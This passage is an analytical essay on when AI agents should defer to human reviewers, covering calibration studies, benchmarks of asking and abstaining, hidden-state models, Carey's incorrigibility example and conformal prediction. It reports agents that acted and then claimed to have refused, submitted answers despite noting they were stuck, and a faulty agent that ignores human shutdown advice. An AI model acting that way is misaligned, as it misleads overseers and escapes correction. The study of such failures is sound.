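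Training worked even better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation before deciding. If the stated accuracy is 70% and the cost ratio is 4, for example, the model multiplies the 30% error rate by 4, gets 1.2, and escalates because this is more than 1. After training, it almost always chose correctly, at cost ratios from 2 to 50 and on film recommendations, which were not in its training data.

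Without the accuracy information, the fine-tuned model was right only about 84% of the time, and it made up accuracy figures to put into the formula. Fine-tuning had taught it to apply the one-shot rule to a probability that someone else supplied, but the billing agent would have to estimate that probability itself.

### Estimates fitted to outcomes

Better estimates can come from the probability that a language model assigns to each piece of text it writes. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (January 2026), Zhang, Xiong and Wu reduced these probabilities to 48 numbers for each attempt at a task, including how confident the model was at the first and last steps and how much its confidence varied in between. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict success from these numbers, using a few hundred attempts with known outcomes.

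Zhang, Xiong and Wu also fitted the model on one set of questions and tested it on another. The table shows results for two difficult sets, GPQA (graduate-level science) and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam):

| Tested on | Source of the estimate | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Text probabilities at the last step | 0.424 | 0.614 |
| GPQA | Fitted on GPQA | 0.102 | 0.706 |
| GPQA | Fitted on simple factual questions | 0.304 | 0.629 |
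| HLE | Text probabilities at the last step | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| HLE | Fitted on HLE | 0.031 | 0.644 |
| HLE | Fitted on multiple-choice questions | 0.504 | 0.645 |

Fitting the model on HLE itself removed almost all of the calibration error but improved discrimination only a little, so the model probably learned mainly how rarely the agent was right. When the researchers fitted it on multiple-choice questions instead, most of the calibration error returned but discrimination (AUROC) was the same. A deployer could correct for that error by choosing a new threshold. On GPQA, fitting the model on a different set of questions also lost most of the gain in discrimination, which a new threshold cannot restore.

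Transfer worked better between similar tasks. An estimate fitted on simple factual questions had a calibration error of 0.070 on questions that require combining two facts, compared with 0.082 for one fitted on those two-fact questions. Zhang, Xiong and Wu also fitted one model on seven sets of questions and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for agents with tools. Its calibration error was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a model fitted on GAIA, but its AUROC was also lower, at 0.647 compared with 0.686. The method requires access to the text probabilities, and these tests applied it to finished attempts, when it is too late to prevent a harmful action.

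In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026), Hathidara trained an agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B to state, at every step, the probability that its current attempt at a task would succeed. The agent attempted each task six times. Part of its reward was 1 minus the Brier score of the stated probability. This term is highest on average when the agent states the true probability.

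In ALFWorld, a text-based game about household chores, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across the four versions of the training. The average stated confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 6% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. Hathidara notes that much of the improvement therefore came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. The stated confidence also distinguished successful attempts from failed ones better, as the AUROC over the first three steps of each attempt rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. In a similar test with a model twice the size, the AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73.

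An agent can reach a high AUROC without noticing that an attempt is going wrong. Suppose half of its tasks are easy, with an 80% success rate, and half are hard, with a 20% success rate. If it states an 80% chance of success throughout every easy task and 20% throughout every hard one, it is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.80. It could use these estimates to decide which tasks to hand over at the start, but not when to ask for a review during a task.

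Hathidara separated the two abilities by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. In ALFWorld, training made the agent better at recognizing which tasks it would fail, but did not detectably improve its ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one. In a second game, TextWorld, training improved this second ability by 0.07 AUROC during the first three steps, but the gain disappeared when measured over the whole attempt. The multiple stopping model depends on the second ability because its beliefs have to change when an attempt starts to go wrong.

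Many tests cannot measure whether a model can tell which of its attempts at a task will fail. *Blind Spots* (2026), for example, asks models for their chance of completing a command-line task before they start, averages five answers, and compares the result with their success rate over repeated attempts. This measures well whether a model recognizes hard tasks, but the forecast is the same for every attempt at a given task.

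Long attempts can also make an estimate look better than it is. In Hathidara's tests on recorded attempts, training raised the AUROC of the agent's stated confidence from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three environments. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored between 0.79 and 0.86. The trained confidence beat this predictor only in WebShop, a simulated online store.

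### Whether agents ask for missing information

An agent may also need help because part of its instructions is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, April 2026) used 300 tasks, half of them software changes and half database queries, and removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each. The agent could discover these gaps only as it worked, and could not fill them by guessing. It could ask a simulated colleague, which answered questions about the missing or obscured details and called any other question irrelevant.

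The table shows how many tasks each model completed in at least one of three attempts, first with all the details and then when it had to ask for them:

| Model | Queries, all details | Queries, must ask | Software, all details | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
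| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These results make the agents' judgment look somewhat worse than it was, because one missed detail is enough to fail a task. An agent with an 80% chance of asking about each detail would ask about all four in a typical task only 41% of the time. Still, no model asked about more than 61% of the missing details in the queries or 36% of those in the software tasks.

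The two GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and worked from wrong assumptions. Gemini noticed more often in the queries, but many of its questions were too broad to get an answer. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

By December 2026, newer models had closed much of this gap. On the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 77%, GPT-6 Astra 65% and Gemini 4 Argon 62%, while GPT-5.3-Codex is still at 4%. The scores appear to be shares of tasks completed. Part of the rise may come from changes in the test, since the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, has gone from 24% for both kinds of task combined to 38%. Newer models also don't always score higher than older ones, as GPT-5.6 Sol scores 32% and the older GPT-5.5 scores 40%.

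Developers can train models to ask about missing details. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model with 0.3 points for each question about a missing detail and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. If a question has probability q of being relevant, its expected reward is 0.3q − 0.1(1 − q), so asking is rewarded on average only when q is above 25%. The researchers chose these numbers to encourage questions, not to match the value of a person's time. A further reward for the share of missing details that the model found lowered the threshold below 25%.

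*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a short account of the same work, reports that training raised a score combining how many details the model asked about and how relevant its questions were. The score rose by 28 points on queries and 17 on software tasks. A model trained only on queries also improved on software tasks, so it had learned something more general than which details tend to be missing from a query.

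### Whether agents hold back when they should

Every task in that benchmark requires the agent to ask questions, so it does not show whether agents interrupt people when nothing is missing. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when they should and only then, using 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task, the agent should act. The other version is nearly identical but has a problem, such as contradictory instructions or a broken tool, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random earns at most 25%.

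Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5%, the highest of 17 models available in spring 2026, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. Gemini was right on 90.5% of the tasks where it should act and 65.4% of those where it should hold back, while Claude was right on 76.5% and 79.0%. The two may have had similar judgment but used different thresholds. The models averaged 80.6% and 59.1%. A model that completed the first version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the second.

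The models did not become more cautious when more was at stake. They refused in 63% of the tasks that changed something, such as sending a payment, and in 62% of those that only required a report. Under a rule based on the harm from mistakes, the threshold for an irreversible action should be higher.

Agents sometimes recognized a problem only after acting. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it carried out the action and then claimed to have refused.

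### Correct judgments that agents do not act on

When the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the times the agent failed to hold back, a tool had already shown it the relevant evidence. The agent may have overlooked the evidence, or noticed it and carried on. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) distinguishes between these explanations with an experiment.

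Agents had up to eight actions to answer a question using a search tool, and the researchers sometimes made the tool return text about something else. After each result, they asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, so that the question would not influence the agent itself. When the tool was broken, the copies called its results useless 97 to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions and kept searching on the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped to answer one of 284 such questions. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 of them right.

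Some agents did not follow their own probability estimates. Researchers asked each agent to estimate its chance of success if it answered now and if it kept searching. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its estimates favored answering, and Qwen2.5-7B did so at 267 of 2,443. Better calibration would not have changed these decisions, because the agents were not using their estimates to make them.

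To find out what the agents responded to, the researchers compared different attempts at the same step. An agent that keeps track of the evidence should stop more often when every result so far has been useless than when an earlier one was useful. The four open models instead stopped more often when an earlier result had been useful, by 2 to 11 percentage points. Part of this could be reasonable, since an agent that has found something useful is better placed to answer. But a separate analysis of the three smaller models found that each additional useless result made them slightly less likely to stop.

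Changing the prompt changed when the agents stopped but mostly did not change their reasons for stopping. When the prompt stated the limit of eight actions, the smaller models tended to answer on the eighth. When the limit was 16, they moved their answers to the sixteenth action, roughly doubled their searches with the broken tool, and did no better. An agent that knows its review budget might similarly time its requests based on the budget instead of its belief. Stating the stopping rule in the prompt worked only partly, for two of the four open models. Showing the smaller models a running count of useless results did not make them use it to decide when to stop.

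The rule worked when the software around the agent enforced it. After five useless results in a row, the software allowed the agent only to answer. Averaged over six conditions, including ones where the tool recovered or never failed, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 50% to 60%, and all four open models also improved. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 partly followed the evidence without enforcement, but it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it. With the rule enforced, its success rate with a broken tool rose from 40% to 51% on a sample of 100 questions.

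This is evidence for putting a deferral threshold in the surrounding software and using the agent's judgments only as an input. However, each judgment in this experiment was easy and concerned a single search result. The agents were less reliable when the broken tool returned text that was on the right topic but lacked the answer, recognizing it as useless in 76 to 97% of cases.

A model's internal activity can indicate the better action even when the model chooses a worse one. In *Represented but Not Used* (November 2026), Luo, Pan and colleagues studied three open models as they navigated a grid or shopped in a simulated online store. The researchers trained a simple linear readout to rank the available actions from the model's internal activity. In the grid, the readout ranked the best move first in more than 95% of the cases where the model chose a worse one. In the store, it identified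 the better of two products in 79 to 89% of such cases.

The readout was trained on examples with known values, so its success shows that the information was present but doesn't show that the model had compared the actions and ignored the result. Pushing the internal activity along the readout's direction had little consistent effect on the model's choices. A different adjustment, based on how the activity changes when one action is better than another, raised the largest model's average score in the store from 0.36 to 0.45. A deployer with access to a model's internal activity could therefore look there for a better estimate of the chance of failure than the one the agent states, although this study measured the value of the next action, not whether the agent needed a review.

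## Whether there is a hidden state to estimate

Anyone can check a forecast that a patch will work by running the patch. The multiple stopping model needs a belief about something else: a hidden state that already exists when the agent decides whether to defer. The thresholds are optimal only if that state behaves in certain ways. Hammar and Stadler's hidden state, whether an attacker is inside a network, meets most of the requirements:

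| What the model needs | Network intrusion |
|---|---|
| A fixed list of values that covers every case | The attacker is either inside the network or not |
| An order of values along which a stop becomes more useful | Blocking traffic helps only during an intrusion |
| Changes of state that do not depend on when the decision maker stops | The simulated attack starts at random, whatever the defender does |
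| Signals whose distribution depends only on the state | Alerts have one distribution in normal traffic and another during an attack |
| A reward that depends only on the state | Partly met, because the reward also depends on which measure the defender takes |
| Labels, or signals that are enough to identify the states | The researchers launched the attacks, so they knew when each one began |

A real attacker could adapt to the defender, and few companies have a record of when past intrusions began. Still, people would agree on what it means for an attacker to be inside the network. An AI agent's hidden state, by contrast, could be one of at least four things: whether its attempt will succeed, whether it is off track, whether its next action is too risky, or what its user wants.

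### Whether the attempt will succeed

Shaikh defines the hidden state as whether the agent's finished answer would be correct. The two values, correct and incorrect, cover every case, and deployers can get labels by letting the agent finish and checking the answer.

If the agent hands over, however, it never finishes, so the hidden state is whether it would have succeeded. That may have no definite answer, because language models choose their words partly at random and the same attempt can end either way. *Divergent Paths* (2026) measured this on AgentClinic, a benchmark in which agents gather evidence and then give a diagnosis, by keeping the evidence from each attempt and having the agent write its final diagnosis ten more times. Some diagnoses changed from right to wrong or the reverse, so even a perfect assessment of the evidence could predict success with an AUROC of only 0.89 to 0.95,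 depending on the agent. Two other benchmarks had no such limit, because the state of the environment determines whether the agent has succeeded.

The probability of success still has a correct value. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures it by restarting an agent many times from the same point in an attempt and counting how often it succeeds. An agent that gives itself a 60% chance is right if 60% of those restarts would succeed.

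Whether an attempt will succeed fits the requirements for signals and rewards less well. Suppose the billing agent will fail because of an edit it makes at step 30. At step 10, its test results look like those of an attempt that will succeed, but at step 40 they do not. The distribution of signals given "will fail" therefore changes during the attempt, whereas it is fixed in Shaikh's model. The benefit of a review also changes, since an engineer who looks at step 10 will find nothing to correct.

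An agent with several reviews left has a further problem, because whether it succeeds depends on when it uses them. The designer would have to define success by what would happen without any more reviews. Shaikh avoids both this problem and the one about rewards by having the agent hand over the whole task once, to a new agent that replaces the attempt no matter where the mistake is.

### Whether the agent is off track

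Whether an agent is off track is a fact about the present, and it is close to what people look for when they decide whether to step in. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, 65% said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction. But it is hard to say exactly when an agent goes off track.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the origin of a failure from its decisive step. The origin is the earliest deviation that led to the failure, and the decisive step is the one whose correction would have avoided it. Suppose the billing agent misreads an old rule at step 5, then at step 20 skips a comparison of invoices that would have exposed the mistake. The origin is step 5, but an annotator could reasonably call step 20 decisive.

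Shen and colleagues compared judgments of this kind with measured chances of success. They took 47 failed attempts at programming tasks by an agent built on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. To measure its chance of success, they restarted the agent from many steps in each attempt, an average of 331 times per attempt. They also asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each attempt. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall. Only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest fall. A human annotator with a background in software engineering did not do clearly better, since the chance of success did not fall at 5 of the 10 of the annotator's labels that the researchers tested.

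The restarts suggest instead defining an agent as off track once its chance of success falls below some level. This gives a definite answer, but someone has to choose the level. In many attempts the chance fell gradually over several steps instead of collapsing at one, and 109 of the judges' 162 labels were on such attempts. The answer also depends on the agent and on how many steps it has left, as Shen and colleagues intend. The same half-finished code could be on track for one model and off track for a weaker one. Switching models would therefore change the hidden state as well as the beliefs about it.

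For many tasks, hardly anything that affects the outcome changes during the attempt. The agent attempted each of 150 tasks eight times, succeeding every time on 77 and never on 28. On those 105 tasks, the outcome seems to have depended on the task rather than on a mistake in a particular attempt.

People can agree closely on when a problem starts if a written rule defines it. For *OS-Sentinel* (2025), two annotators followed guidelines to mark the first unsafe step taken by agents operating phones, and their answers differed by 0.41 steps on average. But some of this agreement can come from convention. The guidelines for *CodeTracer* (2026) tell annotators to mark an ambiguous step as incorrect. Annotators told to mark it as correct might agree just as well, but they would be labeling a different state.

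### Whether the action is too risky

Under the one-shot rule, an action is too risky to take alone when its expected harm exceeds the cost of a review. "Too risky" is the rule's conclusion, so it cannot also be the hidden state that the rule starts from. The underlying facts, such as whether a script will corrupt customer records, are better candidates. Calling an action "too risky" also requires a judgment about how much harm is acceptable, and people differ about that.

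Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, who each labeled the same 125 actions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Turan caused some of this disagreement by giving the reviewers different attitudes to risk and choosing mostly hard cases. Turan also limits the argument to judgments without an objective answer, excluding bank fraud, for example, because someone can eventually verify whether it occurred.

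Human annotators who share a written rule agree more than Turan's simulated reviewers did. Experts trained for *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reached a kappa of 0.82 on which steps of a task were harmful. Three annotators using one rubric for *AURA-Eval* (2026) all agreed on the safety of 70 of 84 actions. Agreement was somewhat lower for whole attempts. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators gave the same safe or unsafe label to 128 of 160 attempts.

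People also seem to agree more about the danger of an action than about how well an attempt is going. Annotators for *AgentBoundary* (2026) agreed exactly on the risk score for an agent's tool calls 91.5% of the time, but on the score for how likely it was to complete its task only 49.6% of the time. Raw agreement can be high because most calls get the same score, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Even so, "this action breaks a written safety rule" is a much better defined state than Turan's result suggests.

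Agreement about a rule is different from agreement about whether an agent may go ahead. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people without software jobs supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions. One action was to permanently delete an old work timesheet, which the assigned task did not require. Of the 34 people who had to approve every action, 12 allowed the deletion. Two people picked at random from that group would make the same decision only slightly more than half the time.

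The way the system asked may have mattered too. Another group first set rules for kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, and could choose to allow each kind, forbid it or be asked. Of the 29 people in this group who were later asked about the timesheet, 17 allowed the deletion. Across all seven actions that went beyond the task, this group's approval rate was 26 percentage points higher than the rate among people who reviewed every action individually, after adjustment for the action and its order. The groups are not fully comparable, because people who set rules saw only the requests their own rules had left open.

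Developers differ similarly. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they give agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained 2.1%. A hidden state based on acceptable risk would have to include who the reviewer is. For much the same reason, Michael and Roesner (2026) argue in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that permissions should be set separately for each user.

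Researchers can avoid the disagreement by planting the problem themselves. Liu and colleagues did this for the paired tasks in AgentAbstain, and three annotators judged between 94% and 98% of a sample of 100 pairs to be well designed. But the planted flaws are of eight kinds with no natural order, including missing details, conflicting evidence and broken tools. An engineer can supply a missing detail in a minute but may be unable to repair an outside service. A designer could rank the kinds by how much a review helps, but the threshold theorem also requires the signals to follow that ranking, and nothing ensures that they do.

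### What the user wants

The off-switch game treats the value of an action to the person as a fixed number that the person knows. An agent that learns by watching the person may be unable to work out that number. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what such an agent can learn when everything that serves one goal would also serve another. Suppose the agent thinks an engineer is equally likely to need invoices in the old format or not to care about the format. An engineer who needs the old format will always choose it, while one who does not care will choose it half the time. Seeing the engineer choose it once raises the agent's belief that the engineer needs it from 50% to only 67%. If the two goals always led to the same choices, watching would never change the agent's belief.

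The agent could ask the human, who may not have a settled answer yet. In the permission study, the outcome for an action matched the participant's earlier stated preference about 75% of the time. The 35 people who wrote standing rules wrote 140 in all, and 114 of those rules required the assistant to ask each time. For access to private data, a rule of "never" would have blocked every unwanted action that day and no necessary one, yet 23 of the 35 still chose to be asked. The study suggests that choosing to be asked may have seemed reasonable to people who could not know which cases would come up.

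If people work out what they want only when a request arrives, a review helps create the state it is supposed to reveal. The multiple stopping model rules this out. The evidence does not prove that preferences form this way, because people with stable preferences who answered some questions carelessly could also produce a 75% match.

### What follows if the state is undefined

These difficulties support an argument against using the theorem for deferral at all:

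1. A belief is a probability that the hidden state has a certain value.
2. A belief can be right or wrong only if something determines which value the state had.
3. For states such as "off track", nothing determines this until someone picks a definition, and reasonable definitions give different answers.
4. The same beliefs can therefore be too high under one definition and too low under another, so "miscalibrated" has no fixed meaning.
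5. The thresholds maximize the expected reward in the hidden state. If the state is undefined, so is that reward, and the thresholds optimize nothing in particular.

Results from Shen and colleagues' judges show how much the fourth step can matter. The judges read 57 attempts, of which 47 had failed and 10 had succeeded. GPT-6.1 Sol found a mistake in 54 of the 57, and OpenAI's o3 found one in 37. If an agent put the chance of a mistake at 80% every time, its estimate would be about 15 points too low by GPT-6.1 Sol's results and about 15 points too high by o3's. Its deployers could recalibrate it to match either judge, but their choice of judge would then determine how often the agent defers.

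The third step is the weakest, because judges can disagree even when there is a right answer. The restarts gave definite results for where the chance of success dropped, even though the judges rarely agreed on the step. A definition can also be vague in borderline cases and still be clear in most.

The conclusion also applies only to thresholds derived from a model of the hidden state. If deployers choose a threshold by comparing actual costs, it lowers those costs whatever the score is supposed to measure. The argument still shows that the theorem gives an agent no guidance until someone has defined a suitable state. There are three main ways to define one.

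### Fitting the states to data

The states could simply be whatever best explains the data. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not ask Periscope viewers how interested they were. They fitted models with between 2 and 12 levels of interest to the record of likes, and kept four levels because that model had the best score on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. (The scores in the preprint do not follow its stated formula, but recalculating them for two to six levels also favors four.)

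The selection criterion favored four levels over six only because it penalizes extra parameters. The six-level model fitted the likes more closely, so the number four is not a fact about the viewers. If that advantage in fit grew in proportion to the data, the same criterion would favor six levels with ten times as much data. This does not matter for calibration, because anyone can check whether the model predicts future likes well. Fitted states therefore give the beliefs something observable to predict, which answers the objection that "miscalibrated" has no meaning.

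States fitted to the billing agent's test results do not show when a review is useful. Krishnamurthy and colleagues could support their assumed rewards with research that found interested viewers were more likely to respond to advertisements. A designer would need similar evidence about reviews.

The data may also fit several models that disagree about the hidden state. Suppose the tests fail 40% of the time, and each result is independent of the one before. Here are two possible explanations:

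| | Share of steps off track | Failure rate off track | Failure rate on track | Belief in "off track" after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Model B | 25% | 70% | 30% | 44% |

In both models the state is drawn afresh at each step, so they predict exactly the same test results and test data cannot distinguish them. Yet an agent with a threshold of 60% would ask for a review after a failure under model A and carry on under model B. This case is extreme because real mistakes persist. Failures therefore come in runs, and the length of the runs helps to identify the states. But a difficult part of the code can also cause runs of failures, and then the fitted state would describe the code instead of the agent.

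### Defining the state by predictions

Another approach, the predictive state representation, replaces unobservable states with the probabilities of observable future events, given what the agent does next. For the billing agent, these could include the chance that the migration works if the agent continues alone and the chance that it works if an engineer reviews the work now. The difference between them is the benefit of the review. Each probability has a correct value in principle, so "miscalibrated" again has a clear meaning.

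The chance of success that Shen and colleagues measured is a single prediction of this kind, and one prediction is not always enough to decide whether to hand over a task. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success in each of two cases, where a wrong answer incurs a loss of 10 and handing over incurs a loss of 3. In the first case, the agent's work is already either right or wrong, and a free test at the next step will show which. The agent should wait for the test and hand over only if the work fails, for an average loss of 1.5. In the second case, success depends on a random choice at the very end, and nothing will reveal the result in advance. The agent gains nothing by waiting, so it should hand over, for a loss of 3.

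The agent therefore needs to predict what it is about to learn as well as how the task will end. An approximate information state is a summary of the past that does both, by approximately predicting the next reward and its own next value. With such a summary, an agent can plan almost as well as if it had kept the whole record. But the resulting policy may not be a threshold, because the theorem's proof relies on a fixed list of states and on an order that Bayesian updating preserves, and a set of predictions may lack one or both.

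Measuring the predictions takes many restarts of the agent. Shen and colleagues could restart theirs only when they could rebuild the exact situation it had been in, which worked for 70 of the 94 attempts they tried. They then ran 15,576 restarts for the 47 failed attempts they studied. They could do this because the tasks ran in isolated containers and software graded the results. A company could not restart a live customer database, or ask an engineer to review the same work dozens of times without remembering the earlier reviews.

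The predictions also depend on the deferral rule. An agent that will ask for help later is more likely to succeed eventually than one that will not. If its deployers change the threshold, they change the chance of success that the agent is supposed to predict, so they have to measure it again.

### Using the reviewer's verdict as the state

The hidden state could also be what the reviewer would say. The agent then has to predict the reviewer's answer, and every review produces a label. Such prediction seems feasible for some decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various situations, and built a system to predict their answers. It was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when its confidence was high. Its accuracy was 66.9% when it had none of a person's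 earlier answers.

Wu and colleagues also found that people's choices were fairly consistent within each kind of situation and often similar to other people's. This is some evidence against the idea that preferences form only when someone asks, at least for sharing data. For these decisions, there is also good reason to treat a person's verdict as the truth, because people have the right to decide who sees their passport number.

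There is less reason to treat an engineer's verdict on billing code as the hidden state, because the code can be wrong whatever the engineer thinks. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, an agent that perfectly predicted the testers would expect them to approve most of the dangerous commands, so it would have little reason to ask. The commands would still do harm even though the agent's beliefs about approval were well calibrated.

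The verdict also doesn't produce the kind of reward the theorem requires. As with other reviews that answer a question, asking is most useful when the agent is unsure of the answer, so the best rule is to ask when the agent's belief falls within a band rather than when it crosses a single threshold.

Finally, a verdict depends on the reviewer and on the form of the request. A designer can add both to the state, along with how tired the reviewer is. But each request tires the reviewer further, so asking now changes how the state develops, which violates an assumption of the theorem.

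### When the true state is not on the list

An incomplete list of states can mislead an agent even if each state is well defined. Suppose the billing agent considers only two states. If it is on track, it expects 20% of its tests to fail, and if it has misread the old rules, it expects 60% to fail. In fact, it has misread the rules and written its tests from the same misreading, so the tests check for the wrong behavior and only 5% fail.

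Each passing test halves the agent's estimated odds of being off track, and each failing test triples them. When 95% of tests pass, the estimated odds shrink by about 45% per test on average. An agent that starts with a 50% belief that it is off track will typically be down to about 0.2% after ten tests, even though it has been off track the whole time, and further tests make it more confident that it is on track.

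This is an example of a standard result about learning in misspecified models. When the true state is missing from the model and the signals are independent, Bayesian updating moves toward whichever listed state predicts the signals best. Here, the agent will conclude that it is on track whenever the real failure rate is below about 39%, whatever causes the failures.

Adding the missing state helps, but the agent's belief in it grows slowly. Suppose the agent also considers that its tests may share its misreading, and at first thinks this one-eighth as likely as being on track. Its belief in the new state will typically be about 24% after ten tests, and will take about 50 tests to reach 93%. If tests written from a misreading failed exactly as often as good ones, no number of tests would reveal the problem. Shaikh's simulated failures that look like successes are such a case. A designer also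 has to think of a state before adding it to the list.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an agent that is supposed to obey a human can ignore the human if it leaves out the true value of an action from the values it considers possible. In the example, the agent can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. Only the human knows which, and the human can recommend an action. There is also a 10% chance that a programming mistake has reversed a sign, so that the agent calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54. Both numbers are higher than 1, so the faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. The fault and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which reduces the expected value by 2.5. Everything else can add at most 1.9, so the expected value is negative whatever strategy the human uses.

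Giving the human a shutdown command does not help if the agent decides whether to obey it, because the faulty agent still calculates that carrying on is better. The agent is uncertain about the value of the risky action but not about its formula, so nothing the human does can correct the formula. The argument that a robot should let a person switch it off assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. Carey points out that with a wrong formula or a wrong prior, those beliefs "will not converge toward the true value". If the agent must obey the command automatically, the human can recommend the safe action and shut the agent down if it does anything else, which gives an expected value of 0.9.

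Carey also describes an error that a check of the agent's predictions would miss. Suppose an engineer always backs up customer records before updating them, but the agent's list of actions has a single entry for updating records, with or without a backup. The agent watches the engineer and correctly predicts "update records" every time, but when it takes over, it updates the records without a backup. The agent scores its predictions using the same list, so the missing distinction never shows up as a mistake. A calibration test that uses the agent's own categories would miss this error for the same reason.

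Carey concludes that a shutdown command should work even if the prior, the reward and the list of actions are all wrong. Carey proposes a small, separate module that watches for the command and overrides the agent, with code simple enough for engineers to verify. Some part of the system has to work correctly, but Carey argues that the whole system should not have to. The override is not enough by itself, because a faulty agent will take a route to its goal where the command does not work, if one exists. So Carey adds that the agent must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it.

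## Rules for deferring that need less of a model

Carey wants the shutdown override to work even when the agent's model of the world is wrong. Several rules for deferring have a similar aim. They do without some or all of the hidden states, transition probabilities and rewards in the multiple stopping model:

| Rule | What it requires | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | Past cases with known outcomes, similar to the new ones | A limit on the average error rate |
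| Learning to defer | Past decisions by both the agent and the engineer, with outcomes | The lowest average cost on similar cases |
| Value of information | Probabilities, and the value of each outcome | A reason to ask a particular question, or none |
| Robust stopping | A set of models that includes the true one | The best result in the worst case |
| Fixed triggers | A list of action types | A review of every action on the list |

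Suppose the billing agent has almost finished the migration and is about to delete an old database table. No code in the repository mentions the table, and nobody has read it for 30 days, so the agent puts the chance that the table is unused at 97%. A mistaken deletion would cost $5,000 and a review costs $50, so the one-shot threshold is 99% and the agent should ask.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases to set a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that plan with a language model. The model proposes four next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model scores each option. The researchers collected 400 scenarios in which they knew the correct option, and chose a cutoff that the correct option's score exceeded in slightly more than 85% of them.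 In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option above the cutoff. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot fails only when the correct option falls below the cutoff, which happens in at most 15% of new scenarios.

The billing agent might give "delete the table" a score of 97%, "archive it" 2% and "leave it" 1%. It would delete the table without asking if the cutoff were 5%, but would ask if it were 1.5%.

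The scores do not have to be calibrated. In a test with kitchen tasks, GPT-3.5 was biased toward the last options on the list, whatever they were. It still met the 85% target but needed help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% for a better model. With this rule, poor discrimination between options leads to more requests for help instead of more errors.

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, use a related method, conformal risk control, for agents that operate phones. A separate model gives each proposed action a risk score, and the agent carries out the action if the score is at most τ. The threshold τ is the highest one for which

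(harmful past actions with a score of at most τ, plus 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of past actions and α is the chosen limit. If a company has records of 999 table deletions and wants a limit of 1%, the threshold can let through at most nine harmful ones. With fewer than 99 deletions on record, no threshold meets the limit, even if none of them did any harm, so the agent must always ask.

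Setting α to 1% limits harmful autonomous actions to 1% of all proposed actions, not 1% of autonomous actions as Feng and colleagues write. If the agent carries out only a tenth of its proposals, a tenth of the actions it carries out could be harmful. The limit also averages over different kinds of action. Among 1,000 proposed actions that include five table deletions, a 1% limit allows ten harmful actions, so all five deletions could be mistakes.

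A limit on average risk also differs from a threshold based on costs. Suppose 90% of the deletions the agent carries out have a 0.1% risk and the other 10% have an 8% risk. The average is 0.89%, which is within the limit, but an engineer should review every deletion in the riskier group.

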